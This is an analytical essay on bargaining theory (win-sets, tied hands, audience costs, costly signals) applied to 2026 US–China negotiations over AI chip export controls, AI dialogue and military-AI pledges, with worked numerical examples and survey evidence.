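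A visibly constrained negotiator must also convince the other side that the proposed deal will pass. Putnam says that a negotiator should present a "kinky" win-set, in which the current offer is sure of approval but one slightly better for the other side would probably fail. Before the 1978 Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany and later explained his political problems to Schmidt at length. Carter convinced Schmidt that he could not lift oil price controls immediately but could do so by 1981.

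### The inspection treaty with a foreign partner

In the inspection example, legislators vote on a treaty that sets inspection intensity, x, from 0 to 100, and the voting rule determines the highest x that can pass. Suppose the American negotiator wants an x of about 40, the partner needs at least 20, and the two sides split the overlap equally.

| Votes required | Highest x that passes | Deal if the partner needs 20 | Deal if the partner needs 70 |
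|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100 | 60 | Possible, from 70 to 100 |
| 67 | 68 | 44 | None |
| 80 | 42 | 31 | None |
| 92 | 18 | None | None |

Moving from a simple majority to two-thirds lowers the result from 60 to 44, close to the American negotiator's preferred 40. But if the partner needs at least 70, the two-thirds rule prevents any deal, even one at 75 that the negotiator would have preferred to no treaty. Even when a deal is still possible, a stricter rule can give the negotiator a worse result. Requiring 80 votes lowers the result to 31, which is further from 40 than 44 is.

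The constraint helps only because this negotiator wants less inspection than the partner does. An American negotiator who wanted an x of 70, perhaps to see more of China's laboratories, would be worse off at 44 than at 60. Whether the Senate strengthens the president's hand therefore depends on what the president wants.

Splitting the overlap equally is also an assumption. If the two negotiators would have settled on 60 for other reasons, the two-thirds rule might not change the outcome, because 60 is still below the limit of 68.

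### Sixty-seven senators and the Panama Canal

American officials used Schelling's argument openly in the 1970s, when they negotiated the return of the Panama Canal. Putnam reports that the secretary of state repeatedly told the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the new treaty. Carter also wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances in the Senate. Panama had asked for about $1 billion immediately as well as annual payments, but it settled mainly for a share of the canal's revenue.

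The constraint was real and easy to see. More than a third of the senators had sponsored a resolution in 1975 against giving up the canal, and in 1978 the Senate approved each of the two treaties by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than required. The Panamanians also had good reason to prefer modest terms to no treaty, since the United States already held the canal.

But Carter did not control the senators, and the two-thirds rule that had helped him hold down the price also let some of them demand conditions after he had signed. Dennis DeConcini of Arizona obtained one that would let the United States use force inside Panama to reopen the canal. Torrijos nearly rejected the treaties over it, and Senate leaders had to add a statement that the United States claimed no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs.

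The Panama Canal negotiations support Schelling's argument but don't prove it. Nobody knows what Torrijos would have obtained from a president who needed only 51 Senate votes, and Carter might have refused larger payments anyway.

### Leaders seldom tie their own hands

Carter inherited the two-thirds rule, but a leader can also create a constraint deliberately, for example by asking parliament to pass a restrictive resolution or by making a public pledge. Political scientists call this tying hands.

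In *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, Evans and colleagues collected eleven studies of negotiations on subjects from nuclear missiles to human rights and trade. In the concluding chapter, Peter Evans reported that leaders generally preferred to keep their freedom of action and seldom tried to tie their own hands, and that the tactic seldom worked when they did.

Eleven cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the editors did not choose them at random. The finding also concerns constraints that leaders created, so it does not contradict the evidence from Panama, where the constraint already existed.

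Research on military threats supports the same conclusion. *Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025) argues that governments making threats do not tie their hands, because they want to be able to back out of a war they would regret. Being stuck with a bad negotiating position is much less dangerous than being stuck in a war, so treaty negotiators might tie their hands more often. But they too may learn during the talks that the other side needs more than they expected, and a leader who has kept some freedom can still adjust.

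### What formal models add

In mathematical models, the conjecture depends heavily on what each side knows. Keisuke Iida, in his models from the 1990s, treated uncertainty about domestic preferences as central to failed ratifications. Asking legislators beforehand may not remove this uncertainty, because they might exaggerate their opposition to get better terms.

In Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff's 1997 model, a legislature somewhat more sceptical than the executive can improve the executive's terms, but one that is too hostile leaves the executive with a worse agreement or none. The 92-vote row in the table shows the extreme case.

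Their model assumes that negotiators choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no agreement, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objects that combining this rule with linear preferences, where each side loses the same amount for every point the deal moves from its ideal, excludes compromises one should expect.

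Suppose the inspection example has no legislators, the American ideal is 40, and the partner's is 80. Compared with no agreement at 0, a deal at x between 40 and 80 gives the Americans a gain of 80 − x and the partner a gain of x. The product of these gains, x(80 − x), is largest at 40, so the Americans get exactly what they want because their ideal is closer to the no-agreement outcome. A domestic constraint could not improve this result for them. Predictions about the effects of domestic constraints therefore depend partly on the choice of bargaining model.

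Most early models placed a domestic constraint on only one side. In *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, Tarar (2001) modeled negotiations in which both sides need domestic ratification. He found that when one negotiator has a high constraint and the other has a low or medium one, the highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other does worse.

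If both sides are tightly constrained, the advantages can cancel out. Suppose the American limit is 68, as under the two-thirds rule, but the partner's parliament now insists on at least 52 instead of 20. The midpoint is 60 again, the same as under a simple American majority and the partner's original minimum. Neither side has gained from its stricter demands, but the range of possible deals has shrunk from 80 points to 16.

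Tarar also found that hidden information can produce the opposite of what Schelling predicted. Putnam describes one way a constraint can backfire. An agreement is worth less to a foreign government if it may fail in the Senate, so that government will demand more to sign. It even has a reason to feign doubts. A president who overemphasises the Senate's hostility may therefore have to offer more to get an agreement.

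Whether a constraint helps a leader also depends on the leader's own supporters. In *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining* (Tarar, 2005), a president elected by the whole nation benefits from being constrained, but this is not true of every kind of executive. The result should favour American presidents, as long as the foreign government knows what limits they face.

### Three bills on chips for China

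Congress is close to writing limits on sales of advanced AI technology to China into law. The details in the second column below come from Roll Call and from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which retells a Bloomberg report. The third column is inferred from those details.

| Bill | Main provisions | Effect on a negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Cannot offer the best chips, and may have to defend a sale of older ones |
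| MATCH Act | Restricts chipmaking machines and their servicing, and gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls | Cannot easily offer China machines, but can put pressure on allies |
| Chip Security Act | Requires exporters to track the location or inventory of advanced chips | Loses little, since it does not prohibit sales |

None of the three bills was law on 5 December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed to include them in the defence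 bill, and the final text was expected within days.

Both houses must still pass that text, and then Trump must sign it or Congress must override his veto. A veto would be a poor way to remove the restrictions, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century and overrode Trump's veto of one on 1 January 2021.

The constraint was much weaker a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority for chips, would also have written existing export controls into law. The Asia Group reports that negotiators dropped it from the defence bill after the White House and House leaders objected. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Trump was able to remove a restriction he disliked.

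They had also seen him trade away export controls. Under a truce reached in Busan in October 2025, the United States suspended a rule extending its controls to affiliates of restricted companies, and China suspended new limits on rare-earth exports. Both suspensions were to last a year, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

### Did the bills strengthen American negotiators?

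China's government had denounced the bills by July, when Congress moved to put them in the defence bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow, 2026). But no Chinese concession on AI is publicly known to have followed. Analysts in *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (Yang, 2026) thought new technology curbs and tariffs were more likely to damage the September summit than to give Trump an advantage.

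The summit went ahead and produced the AI dialogue. In November, the Commerce Department tightened chip rules three days before Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI. These events suggest that the two governments can discuss AI while the United States restricts chips, but they don't show that the restrictions improved the terms.

The bills would also remove a possible side payment. If the Senate's limit in the inspection example is 68 and the partner needs 70, the partner might accept 68 in exchange for chips. A statutory ban would rule out that trade. A ban on Blackwell sales might not constrain Trump much for now. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026) reported that he said in an interview in Shenzhen that he might allow the sales in two or three years, once newer chips had replaced Blackwell. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026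 would end by the middle of 2028, before the earliest date he mentioned. The restrictions on chipmaking machines could matter more, because access to the machines would probably be a better-targeted side payment than chips.

Most of the evidence supports a third explanation, that members of Congress wanted to stop a president who preferred flexibility. Elizabeth Warren said in September that legislation, not talks between the administration and China, should set export policy, according to Roll Call. Chuck Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to negotiate away export controls. Neither presented the bills mainly as a way to get more from Beijing.

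But the administration was itself divided. According to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in May, August and November 2026, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly stalled it, warning of a trade war. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, wanted the action taken, though a Commerce Department spokesperson denied that he had confronted Lutnick. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, noted that the November rule still gave Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers needed more safeguards. A law would reduce that discretion, so it would partly constrain the president and partly help his other advisers against Lutnick.

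Schelling's argument fits the MATCH Act better in talks with allies than in talks with China. If the Netherlands and Japan did not adopt matching controls in time, their companies would become subject to American ones. American diplomats could truthfully tell the Dutch and Japanese governments that Congress had left them no choice, and those governments might prefer to write their own rules. The Dutch government objected to the bill on behalf of ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Congressional negotiators later replaced the bill's outright ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission. Foreign governments could therefore still influence the constraint while Congress was drafting it.

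A ban with a condition for lifting it would give negotiators more to trade. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, but let the president waive the rule. The Soviet Union rejected its trade agreement with the United States the same month. Soviet Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although the decline had begun before the law passed. Romania accepted the condition later in 1975 and received normal trade terms. A similar law on AI could allow chip sales once China accepted verified safety commitments. It would work only if China wanted the chips enough to accept them, and Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s already on offer.

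## Audience costs: the price of breaking a pledge

A leader who has no law to point to can still make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Audience costs are the domestic political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. The damage may be lower approval, more trouble in parliament or, at worst, removal from office.

The audience cost is only the extra anger that comes from breaking the promise. A leader who breaks a promise may also lose credibility with foreign governments, and voters may dislike the new policy for its own sake. If a president dropped a limit on military AI, people who had always wanted the limit would be angry even if he had never promised to keep it.

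The idea comes from research on military crises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the more a leader loses at home by backing down. A leader who is bluffing will hesitate to risk that loss, so one who keeps escalating is probably serious. As the potential loss grows, a leader who would have backed down on the first day may also come to prefer fighting to humiliation. An opponent who understands this has a reason to concede, but if both leaders reach that point, they may fight a war that neither wanted at the start.

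A promise to limit AI could become credible in a similar way. A leader would make the promise in public, and the foreign government would believe it because it expects the leader's citizens to punish a breach.

### Experiments on broken threats

Audience costs are hard to observe, since a leader who fears them will avoid threats that may prove empty. Michael Tomz (2007) got around this with a survey experiment, reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, in which Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out from the beginning, others that he threatened to send troops and then did not. No American troops went in either version, but the president who had made the empty threat did 16 percentage points worse with respondents. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was larger among politically active citizens.

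In Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz's (2012) version, the president explained that he had backed down after receiving new information that intervention was not in the national interest. According to Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, 39 percent of respondents approved of this president, against 33 percent for one who had never made a threat. The difference was not statistically significant, but it showed no penalty for backing down. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) found that Americans punished both Trump and Barack Obama for going back on threats, and that a justification again reduced the punishment.

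These comparisons do not show what people were punishing. A respondent might object to the president's inconsistency, or might think he should never have threatened war. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the second reaction a "belligerence cost". They separated the two by including a president who made a threat and carried it out, and concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. The relative size of the two costs depended on who the leader's supporters were. A promise to limit AI is not belligerent, so only the inconsistency cost could help to enforce it.

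Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people dislike inconsistent politicians in any field, so these experiments are poor evidence that voters worry about the country's reputation abroad. Voters' motive hardly matters to a foreign government deciding whether to believe a pledge, as long as the president would lose support for breaking it.

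Stephen Chaudoin's 2014 experiment on trade agreements is a more serious problem for AI pledges. His respondents read about trade restrictions, and he told some of them that the restrictions would break an international agreement. People with strong opinions about trade judged the policy itself and largely ignored the breach, which mattered mainly to people without strong opinions. If the same is true of AI, China hawks and safety campaigners would judge a broken pledge by whether they had wanted the limit. Any audience cost would then have to come from people who care less about the subject, who are also less likely to hear of the breach.

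### Promises of restraint

Most experiments test threats to act, but most AI pledges are promises not to do something. Levy and colleagues compared the two kinds of commitment in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited online. They used the same story of an invasion, but in some versions the president promised to stay out and then sent troops.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
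|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

Levy and colleagues isolated the effect of inconsistency by comparing presidents whose final actions were the same. Breaking a threat lowered approval by 22 points (29, against 51 for the consistent president), and breaking a promise of restraint lowered it by 12 (41 against 53). When the president cited new information, the penalty for the broken promise almost disappeared, and the president who had abandoned a threat became more popular than one who had never made it. The scenario paired the new information with agreement from military experts, but a follow-up survey found that each helped without the other.

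Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have read "would stay out" as "would stay out for now", which would have made the reversal look less like a breach. Their sample was also much younger than the population, so the exact figures may not hold for American voters as a whole. The figures show little sign of a belligerence cost, since the president who threatened war and carried out the threat was about as popular as the one who stayed out.

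An AI pledge would probably be even easier to break than this promise about a war. A laboratory can train a forbidden model in secret, whereas everyone can see whether an army has crossed a border. A successful threat never has to be carried out, but a country keeping a promise of restraint continually gives up whatever the forbidden system could do. A president who wanted to abandon the promise could also say that secret intelligence showed China cheating. Few voters could check this, and the experiments suggest that many would accept it.

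None of these experiments concerned AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people which AI rules they preferred, not how they would judge a leader who broke one. Researchers could adapt Levy and colleagues' design by telling respondents that a president had promised to keep humans in control of certain weapons and then handed control to software. They could vary how precise the promise was, who revealed the breach and whether the president blamed China.

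### The historical objection

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats so clear that they could not back down, and their publics cared more about results than about whether leaders followed through. People also worried about national honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. There was little sign that threatened authoritarian governments reasoned about democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

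Snyder and Borghard chose the Suez crisis of 1956 as an easy case for audience cost theory because it involved a clear ultimatum and a show of force. Britain and France invaded Egypt, then stopped under American pressure. Snyder and Borghard class it as a case in which the public did not punish a leader for backing down, though Prime Minister Anthony Eden resigned two months later, officially because of ill health. Leaders can also escape blame. For example, the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

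Defenders of the theory reply that historians should expect to find few audience costs. If leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, the costs influence their behaviour without being incurred. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this but answer that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can then see what happens to those leaders.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, another reply, estimated the costs statistically from countries' behaviour in actual disputes. It found that higher costs make a country more willing to start a dispute but also discourage its opponents from starting one, and that the second effect is larger, so there is more peace overall. The estimates depend on the paper's model of bargaining, so they don't refute the case studies, which looked for evidence of what leaders and voters were thinking.

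The objection is fairly strong for AI diplomacy. Snyder and Borghard studied only threats, but a leader who wants to be able to back out of a threat has the same reason to keep a promise vague.

### Who could punish an authoritarian leader

Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage because voters can remove their leaders. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that senior officials can do the same in many authoritarian states. They must be able to organise against the leader without being caught, and must expect to keep their own positions afterwards. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader could be removed. In 1964 the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev, who did not personally control the secret police, and nearly all the other top officials kept their jobs.

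Weeks tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. If a country's threats are credible, its targets should respond with force less often. She estimated that targets responded with force about 27 percent of the time when the challenger was a democracy or a single-party state, but 48 percent when it was a "personalist" regime, in which one ruler controls the security services and senior appointments. These figures are indirect evidence, because many disputes in such databases contain no threat of the relevant kind, according to research that Snyder and Borghard cite.

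China is a single-party state, but Xi heads both the Party and the armed forces and has removed many senior generals. He may now be closer to a personalist ruler by Weeks's criteria, and if so, his colleagues could do little to punish him for breaking a promise on AI. They also might not want to punish him if the breach gave China an advantage.

Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) described a different mechanism, in which the Chinese government tolerates nationalist protests during a dispute. Protesters may turn against the government if it gives way, and they become harder to disperse as the crowds grow. Allowing protests therefore shows that the government is prepared to stand firm, while preventing them shows that it wants room to compromise. China allowed protests in 1999 after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, but stopped them in 2001 after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance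 plane collided.

Snyder and Borghard would not call nationalist protest an audience cost, because the protesters are angry about weakness, not a broken promise. In an AI agreement, such protesters might make it politically risky for Xi to admit American inspectors, which could help his negotiators refuse them. It is hard to imagine the same people marching because China had secretly broken a promise to the United States.

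### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can make a promise more believable without relying on voters or rivals at home. In 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied four kinds of costly signal to AI, the same four that appear in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET |
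|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only after breaking the commitment | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building facilities to test and evaluate AI |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can earn some of it back | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

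Tying hands is the only costly signal that depends on audience costs. The others are useful when a foreign government doubts that anyone would punish a breach, but they have to cost more than the signaling government would have spent anyway. The United States has its own reasons to build testing facilities, so China learns little from them about whether Washington will keep an agreement. Companies likewise invest in interpretable models partly because customers want reliable products.

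Instalment costs suit a promise of restraint better, because the promise has to hold for years. If each country regularly accounted for its AI chips, a government that stopped would alert the other side at once. But security agencies may refuse to supply the records.

### Could anyone catch a leader breaking an AI pledge?

A leader can lose support for breaking an AI pledge only if voters know about the pledge, someone can detect the breach, someone else publicises it, and the wording is too precise for the leader to plausibly deny it. If each of these conditions independently has an even chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is one in 16, and the 12-point penalty in Levy and colleagues' experiment shrinks to an expected loss of less than one point.

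Publicity depends heavily on the political system. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev, 2006) models two ways for citizens to learn whether a policy is good. They can hear it from politicians, though the leader and the opposition both have reasons to mislead, or from news media, which may be inaccurate or biased. Americans have both sources, whereas Chinese citizens have no legal opposition party, and censors could suppress a report that Xi had broken his word.

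The most exact US–China pledge on AI is the Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, and even a breach of that would be hard to detect. Nuclear command systems are among the most secret systems any country has, and an officer who revealed a breach could go to prison. The meaning of "control" is also open to dispute. If software recommended a launch and gave a commander one minute to approve it, a government could say that a human had decided.

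Few voters have probably heard of the Lima statement. Biden made it for the United States two months before leaving office, so Trump could abandon it without breaking a promise of his own. The pledge holds mostly because neither government wants to break it. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, points out that neither country would benefit if an AI system decided to launch a nuclear weapon.

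The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 has a better chance of being noticed. Trump is still in office, and according to a Reuters story published by Military Times (2026), Bessent counted it among the major achievements of the president's trip. A badly mistaken strike could lead journalists to ask whether a human had been involved, and from January Democratic committee chairs could demand answers from the Pentagon. But if the mistake occurred in a small operation, the administration could cite the narrower of Bessent's two versions of the rule, which covers only "major" operations. Even if the operation was large, it could say an officer had approved a list of targets, since neither version specifies how much that officer must know or do.

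Even when a pledge has a precise deadline, officials can sometimes deny breaking it. The White House promised that the AI dialogue would meet again by the end of November. Anyone could check whether it did, but officials can still say that Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen counted.

Negotiators who wanted a pledge to create audience costs would have both leaders announce it in the same words and tie it to something the public can see. For example, the two presidents could promise that no company in either country will release a frontier model until its results on an agreed set of safety tests have been published. Journalists, at least in the United States, could then check whether each model's results were published before its release. They could not do this for a model that a company or an army uses only in secret.

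## Unequal win-sets: democratic and authoritarian partners

Unlike Xi, Trump has to deal with senators and elections. Writers on AI diplomacy draw three conclusions from this difference and often conflate them: an authoritarian leader has a larger win-set, he bargains from a weaker position because he cannot point to opposition at home, and he is less likely to keep agreements. The second conclusion depends on the first, but an authoritarian leader might break agreements whatever the size of his win-set.

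### More freedom to agree, less excuse to refuse

Putnam argued that leaders who are more independent of domestic groups have larger win-sets and should find agreement easier. He cited Yugoslavia's dispute with Italy over Trieste, settled in 1954. The Yugoslav negotiator later played down the difficulty of persuading angry Slovenes to accept the terms, saying the government could "always influence public opinion if it wants to".

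A leader with this independence can override other people's objections but may still have objections of their own. Xi, for example, may be able to admit American inspectors but not want to. A small group of ratifiers can also be hard to satisfy, as China's security organs might be.

Putnam thought that independence from domestic pressure weakens a government's bargaining position abroad, because diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot credibly say that opposition at home rules out a bad deal. He did not test this claim, which holds only if the other side believes that the dictator could concede more. Outsiders often know little about what a dictator's colleagues would accept.

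Suppose Chinese negotiators say their security officials would accept an inspection intensity of at most 40 on the earlier 0-to-100 scale. The Americans need at least 30 and suspect the real Chinese limit is 80. If they aim for the middle of the overlap, they should ask for 35 if the Chinese claim is true and 55 if it is false. Asking for 35 is certain to gain them 5 points over their minimum, while asking for 55 gains them 25 points if the claim is false but makes the talks fail if it is true. The higher demand therefore has the higher expected gain unless the Americans are more than 80 percent sure the claim is true.

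An American president who says domestic opposition rules out a concession can point to the senators who would vote against it. Chinese negotiators have no similar evidence to offer, so the Americans may not believe them even when they are telling the truth, and both sides may lose a deal they wanted. But a government that would lose little without a deal does not need to cite domestic opposition. China's limited interest in American chips, for example, strengthens its position whatever anyone believes about its domestic politics.

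### Which agreements the research covers

In *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002), Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff studied preferential trade agreements between 1951 and 1992. A pair of democracies was roughly twice as likely to form an agreement as a pair with one democracy and one autocracy, and about four times as likely as a pair of autocracies. If insulated leaders had larger win-sets and nothing else mattered, one would expect the opposite.

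Their explanation is that democratic leaders have more reason to want such agreements. Voters in a recession cannot easily tell whether their government caused it by protecting favoured industries. If the government has signed a trade agreement, its partners will complain publicly when it raises barriers, so voters are less likely to blame a leader who has kept the rules.

In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999), Brett Ashley Leeds studied cooperation of all kinds between pairs of countries from 1953 to 1978. Two democracies or two autocracies cooperated more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. Leeds reasoned that democratic leaders find it hard to abandon a policy, while autocrats can change course easily. In a mixed pair, such as the United States and China, the democracy therefore risks being stuck with a deal that its partner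 has dropped.

The evidence on whether states keep their agreements comes mostly from military alliances. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds examined alliances from 1816 to 1944 and found that non-democracies were more likely to break their promises when war came. Major powers were also more likely to do so, and the United States and China are both major powers. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch concluded instead that democracies are less reliable, partly because changing majorities can undo their commitments.

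Whether a government obeys its own laws may matter more than whether it holds elections. Beth Simmons (2000) studied a promise by International Monetary Fund members not to restrict certain foreign payments. Countries with a stronger rule of law were more likely to keep it, but democracy by itself did not help.

Lisa Martin compared democracies with one another in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). She argued that involving legislatures makes a country's promises more credible, because the people who could later obstruct an agreement have already had a say in it. Her evidence included American agreements and how European countries put single-market rules into national law.

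None of this research covers political commitments on a secret technology. Congress had no part in the American promises on AI, so the United States can't claim the advantage that Martin describes. The explanation for trade agreements depends on foreign companies noticing a new tariff, but a forbidden training run might go unnoticed outside the laboratory. High compliance rates can also mean that governments promised only what they would have done anyway, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons may be an example.

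### Would only American companies comply?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They argue that American companies would obey an AI treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains from anything that slows the leading country. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and cloud access, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

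An episode from June 2026 supports what they say about American companies. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Dodge and Hochberg call the wording very vague and think it unclear whether the controls covered the models or only their use. Anthropic still withdrew the models from public release.

The point about China being behind depends on the kind of limit. A ceiling on model capability would let China catch up to the ceiling. A freeze on all new training would keep China in second place if both countries obeyed it, so the danger in that case comes entirely from cheating.

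Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control as evidence of cheating. But Germany was still a democracy in the 1920s when its army secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union. The other powers knew about many of the German violations and did not act, so better inspections would not have solved the problem.

The Soviet record suggests that inspections mattered. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched. In the same years it ran a huge secret germ weapons programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned.

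Dodge and Hochberg reply that nobody can inspect AI in this way, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. This is a good objection to a treaty on how governments use AI, but a weaker one to limits on the largest training runs, which need data centres too big to hide easily.

The export controls they prefer also require governments to track chips. They report that Singapore charged three men in 2025 with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese entities had sought access to such chips through cloud services. If smuggling makes a treaty impossible to verify, it also undermines export controls. If governments can stop the smuggling, inspectors could use the same records to verify a treaty.

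Chinese companies can violate a treaty without Beijing arranging it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, banned production of the gas CFC-11 from 2010. Emissions rose again a few years later, and measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The companies had evaded Beijing's rules as well as the treaty's, and Beijing had little to gain from protecting them.

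China would similarly have its own reasons to obey some rules on AI. According to The Express Tribune, Bessent suggested in September that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. A Chinese company that lost control of an agent or let such weapons spread would endanger China too. Asia Society thinks that biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for technical exchanges, because neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire biological or nuclear capabilities. But China could gain a lot from hiding a military project to build a better model than the American ones, and no foreign measuring station would detect it.

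American law is also a weaker guarantee against cheating than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. They write that American institutions ruled out any form of cheating during past agreements. In 1970 President Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons, but CIA staff kept a small stock of shellfish poison until a Senate committee exposed it in 1975. The episode also counts in favor of American institutions, since a Chinese legislature would be unlikely to publish such a discovery.

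The law also binds American companies only while an agreement lasts. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, both without a vote in Congress. Chinese officials can therefore reverse the American argument and say that China might change its laws and open its data centres, only for the next American president to withdraw.

Dodge and Hochberg make a strong case against a treaty that limits secret government projects without inspections. But they do not show that every AI agreement would be unequal, because they treat China's incentive to cheat as the same for every agreement.

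### The announcement of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, four days after Trump's visit to Beijing ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question at a daily briefing that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reported that both sides said the presidents had discussed cooperation on AI. Bessent had also talked about it publicly, but Asia Society noted in June that Washington had issued no parallel statement on the new dialogue.

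This is a hard case for the theory because at least four explanations fit it. Trump may have kept quiet to avoid provoking members of Congress who distrust China. If so, Beijing could announce the dialogue more freely because its leaders faced less opposition. But Trump had openly approved chip sales to China, which angered those members far more than a dialogue would have.

Asia Society takes the silence as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready. In May the United States had not decided which agency was responsible for advanced models, so a formal statement might have committed officials to a process nobody was prepared to run.

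The two governments may also have wanted different things from the announcement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that in the 2024 talks China treated AI partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks. The American side treated them as a matter of national security and technology policy. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) describes the May summit as a whole as producing a "mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine. A new dialogue suited the Chinese account of the summit better than the American one.

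Finally, Washington may have wanted to keep its options open, as China apparently did on rare earths at the same summit. The White House announced Chinese commitments that the official Chinese accounts left out, and The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* suggests that Beijing wanted flexibility in carrying them out.

Later events count against any explanation based only on the two political systems. In September both governments announced the dialogue, but in November only the American side announced the understanding on military AI. Neither country's political system had changed between the two announcements, so something else must account for the difference.

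The American government was better organised by September, when Bessent was running the talks and the June executive order had given agencies their roles. But public alarm about AI that month also made an announcement more attractive, and it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which mattered more. Records of who drafted or blocked an American statement in May would help answer that question.

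### Size, visibility and stability

A win-set can be large without being easy for foreigners to see or likely to last. The table compares the two capitals on each point, based on the evidence so far.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Large for political commitments, much smaller for treaties | No vote can block Xi, but security officials may resist inspections |
| Visibility | High for votes and public positions, low for classified tests | Low, because disagreements seldom become public |
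| Stability | May change with each election or president | Probably steady while Xi rules, but he could reverse policy without a vote |

Neither country has the larger win-set on every subject, and on global AI rules Trump has been the more reluctant of the two leaders.

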